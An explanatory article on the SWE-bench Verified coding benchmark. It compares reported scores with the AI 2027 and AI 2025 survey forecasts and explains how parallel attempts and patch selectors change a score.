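# Comparing AI coding-agent scores with published forecasts, and whether parallel test-time compute should count

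## What is SWE-bench Verified, and what scores were forecast for it?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that tests AI systems on 500 real software problems from public Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that check whether a proposed fix works, and a system's score is the share of problems it fixes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 with the SWE-bench team, whose original collection, SWE-bench, is larger. It became a prominent measure of AI coding ability, and forecasters predicted what scores AI systems would reach on it by specific dates.

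The best-known of these predictions are 85% by mid-2025, from the *AI 2027* scenario, and 88% by the end of 2025, the median answer in the AI 2025 survey. The best published scores fell short of both. The size of the gap depends partly on whether one counts scores from parallel attempts, where a model tries each problem many times and some procedure picks one attempt to submit. This raises the same model's score by several points. People disagree about whether such scores should count because they disagree about what the forecasters meant and what a benchmark score should measure.

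### One issue from start to finish

Open-source projects keep their code and the history of every change in a repository, often hosted on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a fault can report it in a public message called an issue. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and if the project's maintainers accept it, they merge it into the main code. Careful developers include unit tests, which are short programs that run the fixed code and check the result. SWE-bench consists of problems made from merged pull requests in twelve Python projects. Each of these pull requests also changed the project's tests, and each problem starts with the repository as it was just before the fix.

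OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from sympy, an algebra library. A user had called the function `kernS` on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the program crashed because it used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The issue contains little more than the code that reproduces the crash. An AI system attempting this problem receives the text of the issue and the sympy repository from before the fix.

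The system is an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line and a file editor. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The program that supplies the prompt, the tools and the loop is called the scaffold. Anthropic published a deliberately simple scaffold for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, with a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In the run it describes, the model looked over the repository, wrote and ran a small script that reproduced the fault, changed the source code, and ran the script again to check whether the fault was gone, submitting its work after 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100 steps, and some ended only when the model had used up its context, the amount of text it can take in at once.

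An agent would presumably handle the `kernS` problem in much the same way. It would run the user's code, reproduce the crash, find the path through the function where `kern` is never assigned a value, fix it, and run the code again. It would then submit a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

An automatic grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human developer's fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the test in this group checks that the function returns `(2*x)/(x-1)` unchanged when given that expression. The second group passed both before and after the human fix, and it catches patches that fix one thing but break another. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the `kernS` crash but causes another of these tests to fail gets no credit.

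The agent never sees the tests that decide its result, which are called hidden tests. It can run the repository's existing tests and write its own, but it has to work out from the issue alone what a correct fix should do. Anthropic found that its model often ended a run as if it had succeeded, but the patch then failed the hidden tests. Some of these patches were shallow fixes to problems that needed a deeper change. Others solved the problem but failed unfairly, because they did not match what the tests expected. The human solution also has to be hidden from the agent, because it is public. The research organisation Epoch AI explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it cuts off network access and deletes the later part of each repository's history to stop a model from looking up the answer.

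### What the human annotators added, and what a score means

"Verified" means that software developers screened the problems. OpenAI had found some in the original SWE-bench that no agent could reasonably solve. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the repaired function had to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original problems. Three of them graded each problem, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI took the harshest of the three grades and discarded every problem with a 2 or a 3. This removed 68.3% of the sample, no doubt including some good problems, and the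 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

Most of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, report that the annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the problems and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The annotators estimated more than four hours for only three problems. The human-written fixes for the under-15-minute problems changed five lines of code on average. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives an average of about 17 lines for its own sample of the benchmark in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The time estimates may be optimistic. Brand and Denain also report that when METR had engineers work on four of the under-15-minute problems,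 the work took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four problems are too few to prove much. Nearly half of the 500 problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

A forecast of 85% on this benchmark is therefore about small, clearly described repairs in a dozen well-known Python projects. A newcomer might read it as the much broader claim that AI will do 85% of a programmer's work.

The simplest way to report a result is the single-attempt score, written as pass@1, which is the share of issues solved when the agent submits one patch from one attempt. The agent may run hundreds of commands and discard several repairs, but this still counts as one attempt because it follows a single continuous line of work and submits one patch at the end. Each of the 500 issues is worth 0.2 percentage points, so 85% means 425 solved and 88% means 440. Brand and Denain consider this the score to watch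 because, they argue, it comes closest to what a programmer gets from an ordinary coding tool.

Even a single-attempt score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. The maintainers of SWE-bench run a public leaderboard that accepts almost any design, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. They also keep a separate comparison in which every model gets the same minimal scaffold. If forecasters don't specify which kind of system is eligible, "the best score on SWE-bench Verified" is ambiguous, and people can later dispute which result counts.

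OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflect how much of it a model was trained on. In 2025, however, the scores were still widely quoted.

### The two forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, period by period, a near future in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than any human by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and his co-authors were Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, episode *50*, 2026) that he, Kokotajlo and Larsen worked on it full-time, Dean covered computing power and security part-time, and Alexander,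 a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

The opening chapter, "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", describes coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat and make substantial changes on their own. A footnote to this passage reads, "We forecast that mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified." A neighbouring footnote gives a forecast of 65% for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. For comparison, it lists scores of 38% for Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent of the time, and 70% for a typical skilled person without special expertise.

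The coding footnote has no such comparison. The authors did not state what they took the best existing score to be or whether agents could make several attempts. They first gave a starting score, 72%, in early 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Both omissions greatly affect estimates of how late the forecast was.

The older of the two forecasts comes from a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when many people were asking whether AI progress had hit a wall (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Adam Binksmith directs AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and Dean and Lifland also worked on *AI 2027*. The survey had 421 respondents after filtering, but every question was optional, so fewer people may have answered any one of them. The coding question asked for the best performance on SWE-bench Verified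 by 31 December 2025, and the organisers' rules allowed only single-attempt scores.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 55% when the survey opened. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of 71.7%, which the organisers declined to count because they understood it to come from several attempts. The median combines forecasts made before and after that announcement, and respondents who answered after it generally gave higher forecasts across the survey's benchmarks.

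The forecasts nearly agree, since a score of 85% in the summer could easily rise to 88% by December. On this benchmark, at least, *AI 2027* did not make an extreme forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Dean and Lifland had seen the survey answers before *AI 2027* came out, and both groups could extrapolate from the same steep rise in recent scores.

### When was "mid-2025"?

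Most readers would take "mid-2025" to mean June or July. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), posted in mid-July, compared the two footnotes with the scores at the time and concluded that agents were behind both forecasts. An *AI 2027* co-author replied in the comments that any number in the text referred to the end of its period. This scheme divides the year into three parts, so "mid-2025" runs to the end of August. He pointed to the website's side panel, which shows August 2025, but granted that *AI 2027* had never made this clear anywhere and that the middle of the period was a natural reading too.

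The literal middle of the year is about three months after publication on 3 April, and the end of August is nearly five months after. The end of August is the fair date to use, since there is little reason to suspect that the co-author reinterpreted the forecast to suit the result. He gave his reading well before the August deadline and said in the same comment that waiting until then would probably not change the direction of the result.

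Readers were still confused about the deadline. In the discussion under the October post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one participant took it to be the end of August and asked the authors to confirm. Another counted from August as a whole and so called a model released at the very end of September a month and a half late, though the post had said one month.

### A scenario faster than its authors expected

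Treating *AI 2027* as a prediction is further complicated because its authors thought progress would probably be slower than the scenario describes. In a note they added to the AI Futures Project's web edition in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans do), while their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median is later than the mode when delays can be long but early arrivals cannot be very early, as with most large projects. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that this median had moved later by publication. In July 2025, the co-author who explained "mid-2025" put the team's current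 medians at roughly 2028 to 2033.

It seems reasonable to hold the authors to their 85% forecast, even though they never offered the scenario as a whole as their median expectation, and their own medians implied that reality would run somewhat behind it. In the October discussion, a co-author described the scenario as the team's best guess conditional on the dates it depicts, which would make 85% a forecast for a world of fast progress. But in the footnote they wrote "We forecast" and attached no such condition. They also wrote that their account of 2025 and 2026 was more grounded than the rest because, for those years, they had largely extended existing trends, including benchmark scores. And the forecast looked only five months ahead, which left little time for fast and middling progress to produce different scores.

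### Why anyone checks

Nobody would care much about a footnote on Python repairs if it did not bear on the later chapters. The AI Futures Project spelled out the connection in a four-step method:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Compare events with the trajectory, and if they are roughly on it, estimate how fast they are moving relative to it.
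4. Move the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match.

Early forecasts are useful to check because a claim about 2027 cannot be tested until 2027, when it may be too late to prepare, whereas a claim about the summer of 2025 can be tested that autumn. This works only if the early claims are precise, and many of them were not. The July post criticized a tracker that had credited the scenario with "100% accuracy" based on items that were very general or already true at publication. The post's author could find only two numerical predictions in the opening chapter, the footnoted ones for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, so people have relied on those two footnotes far more than their authors can have intended.

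In the same post, the author calculates that if the benchmark milestones take six months instead of the scenario's three, and everything else stretches in proportion, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. The author called this highly speculative, and it is, because over such a short period a company can change the result by holding back one model for a month. The co-author agreed that the scores should shift people towards slightly longer timelines, but thought that a few early data points could not justify much more than that.

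The assumption of a constant stretch is the weakest part. Commenters on the October post pointed out that a forecast that is a third too fast in its first months may not stay that way, and that an early delay could grow if later progress depends on AI systems that speed up research. When the AI Futures Project applied the method to its own scenario, it multiplied the remaining time but also made a further correction, because it expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the years ahead.

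## How do parallel attempts raise a benchmark score?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4. The model solved 72.7% of the issues when it made one attempt at each, and 80.2% when it made several attempts at each and another model chose which patch to submit. *AI 2027* had forecast 85%, so Sonnet 4 was 12.3 points short on the first score and 4.8 points short on the second.

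### Longer attempts and more attempts

The higher score took more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. A developer can add serial test-time compute by letting one attempt run longer, or parallel test-time compute by running several attempts at the same time.

*SWE-Master* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, tested serial compute by raising the limit on turns from 25 to 150 while keeping the model's context fixed at 128,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads and writes). A turn is one command and its result. With more turns, the agent can read more files, test more repairs and recover from more mistakes. The better of the study's two models reached 61.4% with the 150-turn limit.

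Each parallel attempt starts with the issue and a fresh copy of the repository, and receives nothing from the others. The results still differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead an attempt to a different file. On the `kernS` problem, one attempt might fix the cause of the crash, while another might only suppress the crash at the line where it appears and break some other test.

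A developer can also run several long attempts in parallel. Attempts at the same issue can share preparatory work, such as having a model read every file in the repository to find the relevant ones. The best way to divide a fixed budget depends on its size and on the task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that, on one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones.

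Unlike one longer attempt, eight parallel attempts produce up to eight different patches, but a programmer who wants the bug fixed needs only one. A tester can report whether any of the eight was right, or pick one and report whether that one was right. People sometimes mistakenly quote the two results as the same kind of number.

### Counting an issue if any attempt passes

The score called pass@k is the share of issues for which at least one of k attempts passes the hidden tests. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular issue on each attempt. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

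1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance of solving an issue at least once grows quickly with the number of attempts, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. A model with a 1% chance of solving an issue on each attempt has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and about a 92% chance in 250.

In practice nobody knows p. A tester runs n attempts at the issue, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The standard estimate of pass@k for that issue is then

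1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, for example, there are 45 ways to choose two attempts, and 21 of them contain two failures. The estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53.3%. When fewer than k attempts failed, every choice of k includes a success and the estimate is 100%. The tester averages the estimates over all the issues to get the benchmark score.

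The estimator comes from Mark Chen and colleagues, who explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that the simpler method of substituting c/n for p in the first formula gives answers that are too low on average. Suppose a model solves an issue half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester has only two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and the simpler method gives 0%. One passes half the time, and the method gives 75%. Both pass the remaining quarter of the time, and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%. The estimator gives 100% whenever at least one attempt passes, which happens three quarters of the time, so it averages the correct 75%.

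A worse mistake is to apply the formula to a score for the whole benchmark. For a model that scores 70%, the formula gives a pass@8 of 1 − 0.3^8, or 99.99%. No model gets near this, because failures are not spread evenly across issues. The model fails on some issues every time, so more attempts at those don't help.

A tester can also run several attempts and still report a single-attempt score. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI said it gave the model five tries at each issue and averaged the pass rates, which makes the score less noisy without counting an issue as fully solved just because one try succeeded. However, OpenAI left empty patches out of the average, so a model that produced one correct patch and four empty ones would get full credit for that issue. OpenAI preferred pass@1, the single-attempt score, as its main measure because the model has to make the change without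 knowing which tests will be used to grade it, as a working engineer does.

### Picking one patch to submit

A best-of-n score is the share of issues solved when a model makes n attempts and a selector submits one of them. The selector can be a program, a language model or a mixture of the two. It differs from pass@k because the selector must choose an attempt without seeing the hidden tests.

With the same n attempts, a best-of-n score can never exceed pass@n, because the selector submits one of the n patches, and if that patch passes, at least one of the n passes. The two scores are equal only if the selector picks a correct patch whenever there is one.

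Suppose a model always solves 300 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, solves another 100 half the time, and never solves the last 100. It makes eight attempts at each issue. For the issues it solves half the time, a selector picks a correct patch 80% of the time when at least one attempt produced one.

| Issues | Solved in a single attempt | Solved in at least one of eight | Solved after selection |
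|---|---|---|---|
| 300 always solved | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 solved half the time | 50 | 99.6 | 79.7 |
| 100 never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score out of 500 | 70.0% | 79.9% | 75.9% |

The same model therefore scores 70.0%, 75.9% or 79.9%. The whole difference comes from the 100 issues that it solves half the time. The selector doesn't affect the result on the other issues, because the patches for each one are either all correct or all wrong. Going from eight attempts to sixteen would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the 79.9%, because eight attempts already produce a correct patch for nearly all of the issues that the model can solve.

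Running more attempts doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the result depends heavily on the selector. A selector that picked at random would submit a correct patch for half of those 100 issues, and the score would go back to 70%. One that tended to pick plausible but wrong patches could bring the score below 70%.

Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, mentions a few ways to select an answer from parallel attempts. A system can take a vote and use the most common answer, have a second language model check the work, or use a scoring function trained to predict which answer is best. Voting suits questions with short answers, such as a sum, better than it suits code, because two correct patches can differ on every line.

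A coding agent can also select among candidate patches by writing new tests and running them. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights model for research on code generation, describes generating 40 new unit tests for each issue alongside the candidate patches. This procedure raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.9% to 65.8%. The gain of nearly 12 points is larger than most, though the model started from a low score. With majority voting instead, the score rose gradually with the number of candidates and levelled off at 24 candidates.

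*CWM* calls both of its scores pass@1. This has some logic, since the system submits only one patch per issue in each case, but it means that a model with a pass@1 score may have made more than one attempt. To find out, readers have to check the description of the method, which is often in an appendix.

### What Anthropic did for Claude 4

Anthropic put its description in an appendix too. It calls the higher scores for Claude 4 "high compute" and gives a recipe for them in three steps:

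1. The model makes multiple attempts in parallel.
2. Anthropic discards the patches that break the visible regression tests in the repository.
3. An internal scoring model chooses the best of the patches that are left.

Anthropic states that it used no information from the hidden tests. The visible regression tests check only that what used to work still works, so even a patch that did nothing would pass them. The scoring model is therefore needed for the harder task of judging whether a patch fixes the problem the user reported.

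The recipe raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The higher scores correspond to solving 397 and 401 of the 500 issues. The lower scores don't correspond to whole numbers of issues, so they are presumably averages over several runs.

Anthropic says only that it made "multiple" attempts, which could mean four or four hundred, and the difference would affect what we can conclude about the model from its 80.2%. Anthropic also doesn't give the cost or explain how it trained the scoring model, which outsiders can't use. It gave more detail about the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at least on some benchmarks. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* reports that the company generated 256 responses per question on GPQA and AIME, which are sets of hard science and mathematics questions, and used a learned scoring model to pick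 the best. Anthropic used a similar approach on SWE-bench Verified. But 256 is a poor estimate of the number of attempts behind Claude 4's coding scores, because an attempt at a coding issue may involve dozens of commands and costs far more than an answer to an exam question.

Without the number of attempts or the pass@n score, readers also can't tell how good Anthropic's selector was. It may have found nearly every correct patch that Sonnet 4 produced, or it may have missed many. If it missed many, a better selector could raise the score further without any change to the model.

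OpenAI published a different kind of score, pass@8, for codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent. *Your Robot Dev Team* reports that the model's single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified was 72.1%. *Introducing Codex* states the model's settings, including a context of 192,000 tokens and the "medium" reasoning effort that customers would get. But a pass@8 score uses the hidden tests to decide which of the eight patches counts, and a customer who runs Codex eight times on a new bug has no such tests for choosing among the patches.

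Codex-1's pass@8 score is an upper limit on what any selector could achieve with those eight attempts. Sonnet 4's 80.2% is the result of one particular selector, so the two scores are not comparable, even though both involve several attempts. In the worked example, the same model with the same eight attempts would have scored four points higher under OpenAI's measure than under Anthropic's.

### Finding a correct patch is easier than recognizing it

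Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many more issues a fairly weak model could solve with repeated attempts. They tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier-to-run collection from the same family as SWE-bench Verified. Using an open-source scaffold, the model made up to 250 independent attempts at each issue. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%.

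Comparing the 56% with 43% is a little unfair, because the 56% relies on the hidden tests to select a correct patch from the 250. Brown and colleagues count it as improved performance because they treat coding as a field where tests can check answers automatically. That is reasonable when a programmer already has a good set of tests. On SWE-bench the agent doesn't have the hidden tests, so the 56% is better understood as an upper limit on what it could score by choosing among the patches itself.

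They also found that the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, which they call coverage, often follows a regular curve. If c is coverage and k is the number of attempts, then roughly

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

with a and b fitted to the model and the task. For SWE-bench Lite, a curve of this form through the two scores above predicts about 27% for five attempts. The measured figure was 29.6%. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 over the whole benchmark, while one attempt each with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. That is a real saving for anyone who can recognize the correct patch among five.

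Recognizing a correct answer among many attempts is difficult. Brown and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they used voting or a scoring model to choose an answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but these methods failed to select one for most of them. The additional correct answers were on problems that the model nearly always got wrong, so a vote is bound to miss them.

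Coding selectors show the same flattening. A comparison in *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists best-of-n scores on SWE-bench Verified for Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, which scored 37.0% with 80 attempts per issue, 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500. Going from 160 to 500 attempts per issue added 170,000 attempts across the benchmark and solved five more issues.

### When the tests let mistakes through

One possible way around the problem is to keep making attempts until one passes the tests, then submit it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this can improve results only up to a limit if the tests sometimes accept a wrong answer.

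Suppose each attempt by a weaker model at a problem has a 20% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests anyway, and a 75% chance of failing them. More attempts make it more likely that at least one will pass, but a passing attempt is still correct only 80% of the time (20 in 25). A stronger model that solves the problem 85% of the time in one attempt will therefore beat the weaker model on it, no matter how many attempts the weaker model makes.

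Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises that also have extended versions with many more tests. For each model, they generated at least 200 answers per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests to accept or reject each answer, and the extended tests to check whether accepted answers were correct. Weaker models produced a higher proportion of answers that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. One wrong answer that passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they used only whole numbers.

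Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong answer does some harm. They gave a correct answer a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for an accepted wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation was free. This is because models solve the easy exercises in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where an answer that passes is more likely to be a false success. For some model families, however, the rate of false successes grew only slowly, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

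These results apply only partly to SWE-bench Verified. The ceiling applies, because any tests that an agent finds or writes will be imperfect. Tests written by a model may be worse than the human ones in this study, since they can reject correct patches as well as accept wrong ones. But the penalty does not apply, because a wrong patch scores zero on the benchmark, the same as submitting nothing. A company that wants the highest score therefore has no reason to stop at five attempts, though it may well have one if it intends to use the patches.

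### Tournaments and second tries

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how much selection can help a strong coding agent. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, they tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on all 500 issues. Unlike Anthropic, they reported the number of attempts and how often the selector was right.

The selector is a knockout tournament. The model makes 16 independent attempts at an issue, then writes a short summary of each, covering how it interpreted the problem, what it tried and where it got stuck. The selector pairs the summaries, and the model votes eight times per pair on which attempt looks better. The attempt with more votes advances, and the rounds continue until one remains. The model judges its own attempts without any information from the hidden tests.

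In the researchers' tests, comparing summaries worked better than comparing full records of the attempts, which are long and full of irrelevant output. Pairs worked better than larger groups, and going much beyond eight votes added little. The tournament alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 67.4% to 73.6%.

The full method adds a second round of attempts, which makes it partly serial. The first tournament stops when four attempts remain. The model is then given the summaries of those four and makes 16 new attempts in fresh copies of the repository. A second tournament picks one of the new attempts to submit. Opus 4.5's scores at each stage were as follows:

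| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| First 16 attempts, on average | 70.9% |
| The four that the tournament kept, on average | 75.0% |
| The 16 new attempts, on average | 76.0% |
| The patch that the second tournament chose | 77.6% |

All five models improved, by between 4.4 and 8.4 points. The gain depended on how many summaries each new attempt received and how they were picked. In a trial on 100 issues with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving each new attempt the summary of one earlier attempt raised the average from 72.7% to 73.8%. Four summaries picked at random raised it to 76.9%, and four picked by tournament raised it to 79.3%.

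The detailed counts for Opus 4.5 can replace the invented numbers in the worked example. In its first 16 attempts at each issue, the model solved 209 issues every time, failed 73 every time, and had mixed results on the other 218, compared with 100 mixed issues in the example. Its pass@16 was 85.4%. The full method scored 77.6%, a gain of 6.7 points, while a perfect selector would have gained 14.5 points from those 16 attempts alone.

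It fell short because judging patches is hard. When a pair in the first tournament contained one attempt that passed the hidden tests and one that failed, Opus 4.5 chose the passing one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. In the final of that tournament, where most of the easy decisions had already been made, it was right in only 55.6% of such pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than chance in the second tournament, at 48.3%, and that tournament added less than half a point to its score. The models were better judges on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, probably because a command's output often shows whether the task is done. With a code change, the judge has to guess from a summary whether the code will pass tests it has never seen.

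The second round of attempts mostly reuses solutions that the model has already found. Opus 4.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time when all four summaries came from successful attempts, and 0.1% of the time when none did. The second 16 attempts solved only one issue that all of the first 16 had failed. The method can also lose solutions. For eight issues, the first tournament eliminated every correct attempt, and the number of issues that Opus 4.5 failed every time rose from 73 to 94. The gain came from the increase in issues it solved every time, from 209 to 350.

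Kim and colleagues' method uses 32 attempts per issue and more than 200 votes. The new attempts are shorter, about 14 steps instead of 41, because the summaries save the agent a lot of exploring. Even so, the 32 attempts together take about 22 times as many steps as a single attempt, not counting the votes, for a gain of 6.7 points. Anthropic's "high compute" method gained a similar amount for Claude 4, but nobody outside the company knows how much compute it used.

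Scores rise less when the compute budget is smaller. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes making three attempts per issue and choosing one by pairwise comparison. This added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses parts of earlier attempts instead of starting each one from scratch. It cost up to 17.4% less than plain parallel sampling and solved more issues.

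Letting the agents work together may help more than adding more independent attempts. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model use 100 agents on each of 12 long tasks, such as writing formal proofs. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks. On these tasks, though, a program could score every attempt and keep the best, so the researchers avoided the problem of choosing a patch without the hidden tests.

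## How far behind schedule did SWE-bench Verified scores fall?

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. By then the best single-attempt scores were just under 75%, and the best parallel score was 80.2%. No developer published a score above 85% until 7 April 2026, a little over seven months after the forecast date. Developers took about two and a half times as long as forecast, counting from the publication of *AI 2027*.

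People who graded the forecast before then reached very different conclusions. One writer judged progress to be weeks behind schedule, while another put it at about half the forecast speed. They disagreed mainly about which score to measure progress from and whether to count parallel attempts.

### The scores by date

The table gives the scores developers reported for the models at the centre of the dispute. A dash means the developer announced the model without a parallel score.

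| Released | Model | Single attempt | Parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – |
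| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | – |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | – |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | – |

All but one of these models are Anthropic's because the company held the top published score for most of the period. When it released Opus 4.5, for example, Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* listed OpenAI's best model at 77.9%, three points lower, and Google's at 76.2%.

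Some sources give Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score as 63.7% instead of 62.3%. According to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, the higher score covers only 489 of the 500 issues. That is about 311 solved issues, or 62.3% of 500, so the lower score is apparently the same result with the 11 missing issues counted as failures. The parallel score of 70.3% seems to cover the same 489 issues and would be about 68.8% on the full set.

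GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 is too small to mean anything, because the two models were not scored on the same number of issues. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gives a score on all 500, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% on the full set if it had failed the other 23 issues, and 76.1% if it had solved them all.

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported 77.2%, averaged over ten trials, and 82.0% with the same parallel method it had used for Claude 4. It used a simple scaffold with two tools for both results. For the 77.2% result, it also added a prompt instruction to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write tests first. With a million-token context, the model scored 78.2% in single attempts. Anthropic kept 77.2% as its main result because it had linked the larger context to recent faults in its service.

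In spring 2025, 85% looked like a reasonable extension of the trend. A commenter on the July 2025 post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* listed the single-attempt scores of successive Sonnet models as 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. Scores rose by about 3.5 points a month, and the commenter calculated that at that rate they would reach 83% by the end of August. Only the first three scores existed when *AI 2027* came out, but they rose at almost the same rate.

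The gains then became much smaller. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* compares nine of Anthropic's results, excluding scores that used parallel test-time compute. The early releases each added between 9 and 16 points, and the later ones between 0.52 and 3.7. The forecasters had extrapolated the earlier trend shortly before it slowed.

### When did a score first pass 85%?

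For more than four months after Opus 4.5, the top scores hardly moved. *Claude Opus 4.7 Just Dropped* gives 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both below Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

Anthropic then published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model averaged 93.9% over five trials, so the best published score rose from 80.9% to 93.9%, with no best score near 85% in between.

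Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. If only models open to ordinary customers count, the relevant model is Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, on 16 April. Noqta (2026) reports its score as 87.6%. The delay is almost the same length with either model.

Codesota's *SWE-bench* (2026), a list of published results, is a poor guide to when scores passed any particular mark. It names Opus 4.7 as the record holder and leaves out Mythos Preview. It also lists a score of 55.2% for Claude Opus 4 in March 2025, two months before Anthropic released that model with a score of 72.5%.

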